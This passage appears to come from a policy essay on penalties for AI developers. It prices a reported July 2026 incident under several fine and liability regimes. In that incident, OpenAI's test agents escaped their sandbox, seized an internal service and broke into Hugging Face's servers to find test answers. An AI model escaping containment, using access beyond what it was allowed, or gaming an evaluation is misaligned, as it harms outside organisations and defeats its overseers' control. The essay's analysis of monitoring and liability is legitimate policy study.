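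### Whether corporate fines change conduct

The best evidence that corporate penalties work comes from price-fixing, where Davies and colleagues estimate that enforcement deters about two-thirds of the harm. That figure covers all enforcement, so it doesn't show what fines achieve alone. Fines don't reform every firm. The European Commission caught nearly a fifth of the firms in Ormosi's data more than once, although some may have joined their second cartel before the Commission punished them for the first.

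Workplace accidents offer a longer record. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for injuries, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, as insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Better machinery explains some of the fall. Employers were also paying for common injuries that they could count, while a developer may never see the rare disaster it is supposed to prevent. The frontier AI laws are too new to provide evidence.

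A common objection is that the company's fine falls on shareholders and customers, who didn't decide to skip the safeguard. But shareholders received the $100 million saved by skipping it, so it is hard to call them bystanders. The fine also gives them a reason to choose directors who prevent breaches. That incentive is weaker where founders control the votes, but founders usually own a lot of shares. A founder who owns 2% of the company would gain $2 million from skipping the safeguard and lose an expected $10 million from the $2 billion fine.

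Competition partly protects customers from bearing the fine. A fine for a past release doesn't make it more expensive to serve the next customer, and a developer that raised its prices to recover the money would lose business to rivals that had obeyed the law. If every developer had to pay for the risk that remains even with safeguards, prices would rise across the industry. That would be reasonable, because users would be paying for a danger that strangers now bear without compensation.

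The objection holds for managers whose pay depends on the release date and who own few shares, and for employees who could lose their jobs over a decision they opposed. That is a reason to add personal penalties for the people who decided, while keeping the company's fine so that shareholders don't keep the savings from skipping the safeguard.

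## One incident priced under each approach: the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. The incident is an awkward case for every penalty approach because OpenAI hadn't released the main model and the known damage was small.

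### What happened

The test measured how well the models could hack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission |
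| June 27 | An alert led staff to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal OpenAI service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests after making some repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which nobody had yet linked to OpenAI |
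| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated a new alert and made the connection |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report |

Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in by itself. OpenAI contacted it on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents held login details Hugging Face already knew an attacker had taken.

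The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and used accounts on other companies' services. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

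The only public dollar figure appears to be $100 million, and it does not measure the loss. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for computing power worth that much to help build cyber defences.

### California's response

On August 10, a state emergency official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law mainly requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. California's legislators had narrowed the bill to require reports of hacking only when it caused physical harm. New York's bill at the time also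 covered hacking that had only the potential for serious harm, San Francisco Public Press reported.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It would also require stronger protection against models escaping internal controls.

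Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for smaller ones. That worry is minor as long as the law's main duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The narrow definition of an incident is a more serious weakness, because it would seem to exclude an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any data.

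California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on November 16. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance (Associated Press, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). The state has yet to prove these allegations.

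In his announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Economists object to externalities for the same reason.

### Expected harm on July 7

The best decision to price for a harm-based fine is OpenAI's choice to resume the tests on July 7, two days after it found that agents had taken over one of its services.

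The missing safeguard was monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it didn't run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The version available in July might have done worse. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and the June alert didn't stop the test.

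Every number in the next table is a guess about what a careful person with all of OpenAI's information would have expected on July 7. The table leaves out extinction.

| Possible result of resuming without monitoring | Damage to others | Chance | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A break-in that the victim contains within days | $20 million | 25% | $5 million |
| Disruption at many companies | $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
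| A disaster | $50 billion | 0.05% | $25 million |
| Total | | | $40 million |

If we also assume that monitoring would have cost $10 million, including the cost of any delay, and reduced each risk by 90%, it would have prevented $36 million of expected harm and been well worth its cost.

Whether monitoring was worth requiring depends on the date of the estimate. In early May, before any of the warnings, a careful person might have put each probability at a tenth of these figures. Monitoring would then have prevented only $3.6 million of expected harm, less than its cost. By July 7, it was worth requiring because of what OpenAI's staff had seen since early May.

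That knowledge was scattered across OpenAI, which says the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know how significant the messages between agents were. A regulator should still count what the whole company knew, or developers would gain by keeping their safety teams from sharing information.

Outsiders can't fully check what OpenAI knew. OpenAI limited METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excludes the first warning in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

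The cost of the precaution is uncertain too. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, at what it called significant cost. If the only effective precaution on July 7 had been a pause costing $200 million, the pause would have been worthwhile only if the chance of the $50 billion disaster exceeded about one in 240.

### The harm-based fine

The formula also uses a detection probability. Suppose outsiders learn of unmonitored tests only when agents break into another company, which has a 26% chance of happening in this case. If victims trace 65% of such break-ins to the developer, and 60% of traced cases end in a penalty, the detection probability is about 10%. The harm-based fine is therefore $40 million divided by 0.10, or $400 million. The gain-based fine is $100 million.

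The probability of being caught should not be set at 100% just because everyone now knows about this case. That would cut the fine to $40 million, and a developer that thought it would get away with the same conduct nine times in ten would face an expected fine of only $4 million.

OpenAI's public disclosure is a reason to reduce the fine, but perhaps not by much. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might well have identified OpenAI anyway.

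The fine should be for the missing monitoring, not for running the test. Developers need to know what their models can do before they choose safeguards for a release, and a charge on testing would discourage them from finding out. OpenAI could have monitored for an escape without making the model refuse the test's hacking problems.

### Compensation and Weil's addition

Hugging Face would have a fairly strong negligence claim. OpenAI had received several warnings and already owned the monitoring tools, so the court wouldn't have to devise a new precaution. A criminal case would be harder to make. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that the crime of hacking requires someone to act knowingly.

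If Hugging Face lost $20 million, the table's figure for a contained break-in, ordinary compensation would also be $20 million. Weil's formula adds a share of the expected uninsurable harm. With the limit of insurable harm at $10 billion, only the $50 billion disaster counts, so N is $25 million.

The compensable harm expected on July 7 was $15 million, the sum of the table's first two rows. Hugging Face's actual loss was higher, at $20 million, because the expected figure accounts for the 74% chance that nothing would happen. Monitoring would have reduced the small and large risks equally, so the two elasticities cancel out. The punitive damages are therefore $25 million × 20/15, or about $33 million. With the $20 million loss added, OpenAI would owe about $53 million in total.

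These punitive damages are less than twice the compensation, well within the ratio that American courts usually allow, but the rule against punishing a company for potential harm to people outside the case would still be a problem. If the chance of disaster had been one in 100 instead of one in 2,000, the punitive damages would be $667 million, or 33 times the compensation, and the ratio would be a problem too.

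A private claim also needs a willing plaintiff. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and the two companies worked together on the investigation. A victim in that position may prefer free computing power to years in court, and such an agreement need not include compensation for the risk to everyone else. The state's lawsuit doesn't depend on the victim's willingness to sue. But it asks for court-ordered changes, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and these wouldn't require anyone to estimate N.

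### The maximum fines in California and the EU

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but the fine probably doesn't apply to the break-in itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside both the law's disclosure rules and its enforcement rules. California could still seek the fine if it proved that OpenAI had broken its own published framework or misled people about catastrophic risk.

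OpenAI's proposed amendment would sensibly make the missing monitoring a violation. But unless legislators also raised the maximum fine, a developer that skipped a $10 million precaution and had a 10% chance of paying $1 million would expect to lose only $100,000, which is about 100 times too little to enforce the rule.

The EU's maximum fine would be much larger. If OpenAI's turnover in 2025 was $13 billion, the maximum of 3% would be $390 million, which is close to the harm-based fine only by coincidence. A decision in 2027 would use 2026 turnover, which could raise the maximum to around $1 billion.

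There are two obstacles to an EU fine. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, after the break-in. Europe's reporting rules also may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part, so the Commission might have had more success with a case about that model.

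### What an approval rule would have covered

A rule requiring approval before release would not have stopped this incident. OpenAI (2026) first described the main model as "pre-release", then explained on July 28 that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI would therefore have had no reason to apply for approval.

The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint demand by 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. This blurs the difference between testing a model and releasing it, which matters because a law that applies only to releases would not cover the test, however dangerous it was.

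Approval before release could lead to more tests like this one, since developers would have to show regulators what their models can do. An approval scheme therefore needs rules for the tests, such as continuous monitoring and a named person with the authority to stop them. Regulators might have been able to impose such rules through a training permit, which *Certified Safe* proposes. The prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold based on computing power that covered one would probably have covered the other.

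A regulator would also have needed to hear about the warnings. If it had relied on the leaders who handled the July 5 alert, it would have missed the same clues they did. Government evaluators working inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have had a better chance, as long as they could talk to the team that noticed the problem in May.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have asked why the monitors weren't running on the riskiest tests. The shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop the test and its staff decided not to.

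### The results side by side

The table compares what OpenAI would pay under each approach with what monitoring would have saved it, on average, as of July 7. The figures for fines use the 10% detection probability. Those for lawsuits use an assumed 39% chance that a break-in leads to a successful claim, which is the earlier 65% multiplied by the earlier 60%.

| Approach | Payment in this case | Expected saving from monitoring | More than its $10 million cost? |
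|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based fine | $400 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Gain-based fine | $100 million | $10 million | Equal |
| Compensation alone | $20 million | $5 million | No |
| Compensation plus Weil's addition | $53 million | $14 million | Yes |
| SB 53 maximum, if it applied | $1 million | $0.1 million | No |
| EU maximum, if it applied | $390 million | $39 million | Yes |
| Approval before release | $0 | $0 | No |

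Weil's approach would have been enough to make monitoring worth its cost, even though OpenAI would owe less than a seventh of the harm-based fine. OpenAI would owe damages for any break-in that led to a successful claim, and break-ins were fairly likely under these guesses.

The dates, warnings, number of servers and legal maximums are known, but the dollar losses, probabilities and cost of monitoring are guesses. The next table shows the results of changing one guess at a time.

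| Guess | Range | Harm-based fine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the $50 billion disaster | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 | $155 million to $5.15 billion |
| Detection probability | 35% to 5% | $114 million to $800 million |
| Chance of disruption at many companies | 0.1% to 5% | $310 million to $800 million |
| Cost of a contained break-in | $5 million to $100 million | $363 million to $600 million |

The chance of disaster affects the fine far more than any other factor, and Hugging Face's actual loss, which accountants could measure, affects it least. Even if that loss were the full $100 million in computing power that Delangue requested, the fine would rise by only half.

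### What the small damage reveals about the risk

The limited damage is only weak evidence that the tests were never very dangerous. On the guesses above, the victim would contain the damage in 96% of break-ins. If the chance of disaster were 20 times higher, at 1%, the figure would still be 93%. A contained break-in is almost equally likely in both cases, so seeing one gives a regulator hardly any reason to prefer the lower estimate.

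The incident is better evidence of how often agents break into other companies' systems. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its Claude models had escaped from tests and got into three outside organisations, as Engadget notes. If the chance of a contained break-in were 50% instead of 25%, expected harm would rise slightly, to $45 million. But the detection probability would double to about 20%, because more frequent small break-ins make careless testing easier to catch, so the harm-based fine would fall to $225 million.

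To estimate the chance of a worse outcome, a regulator would have to study how close the agents came to causing one. They altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached the live service. If it had, it might have affected the many companies that download models from the platform. But the agents were looking for test answers, not trying to cause damage, and some refused to take part. OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle how much weight to give each of these facts, and California says the company has answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages.
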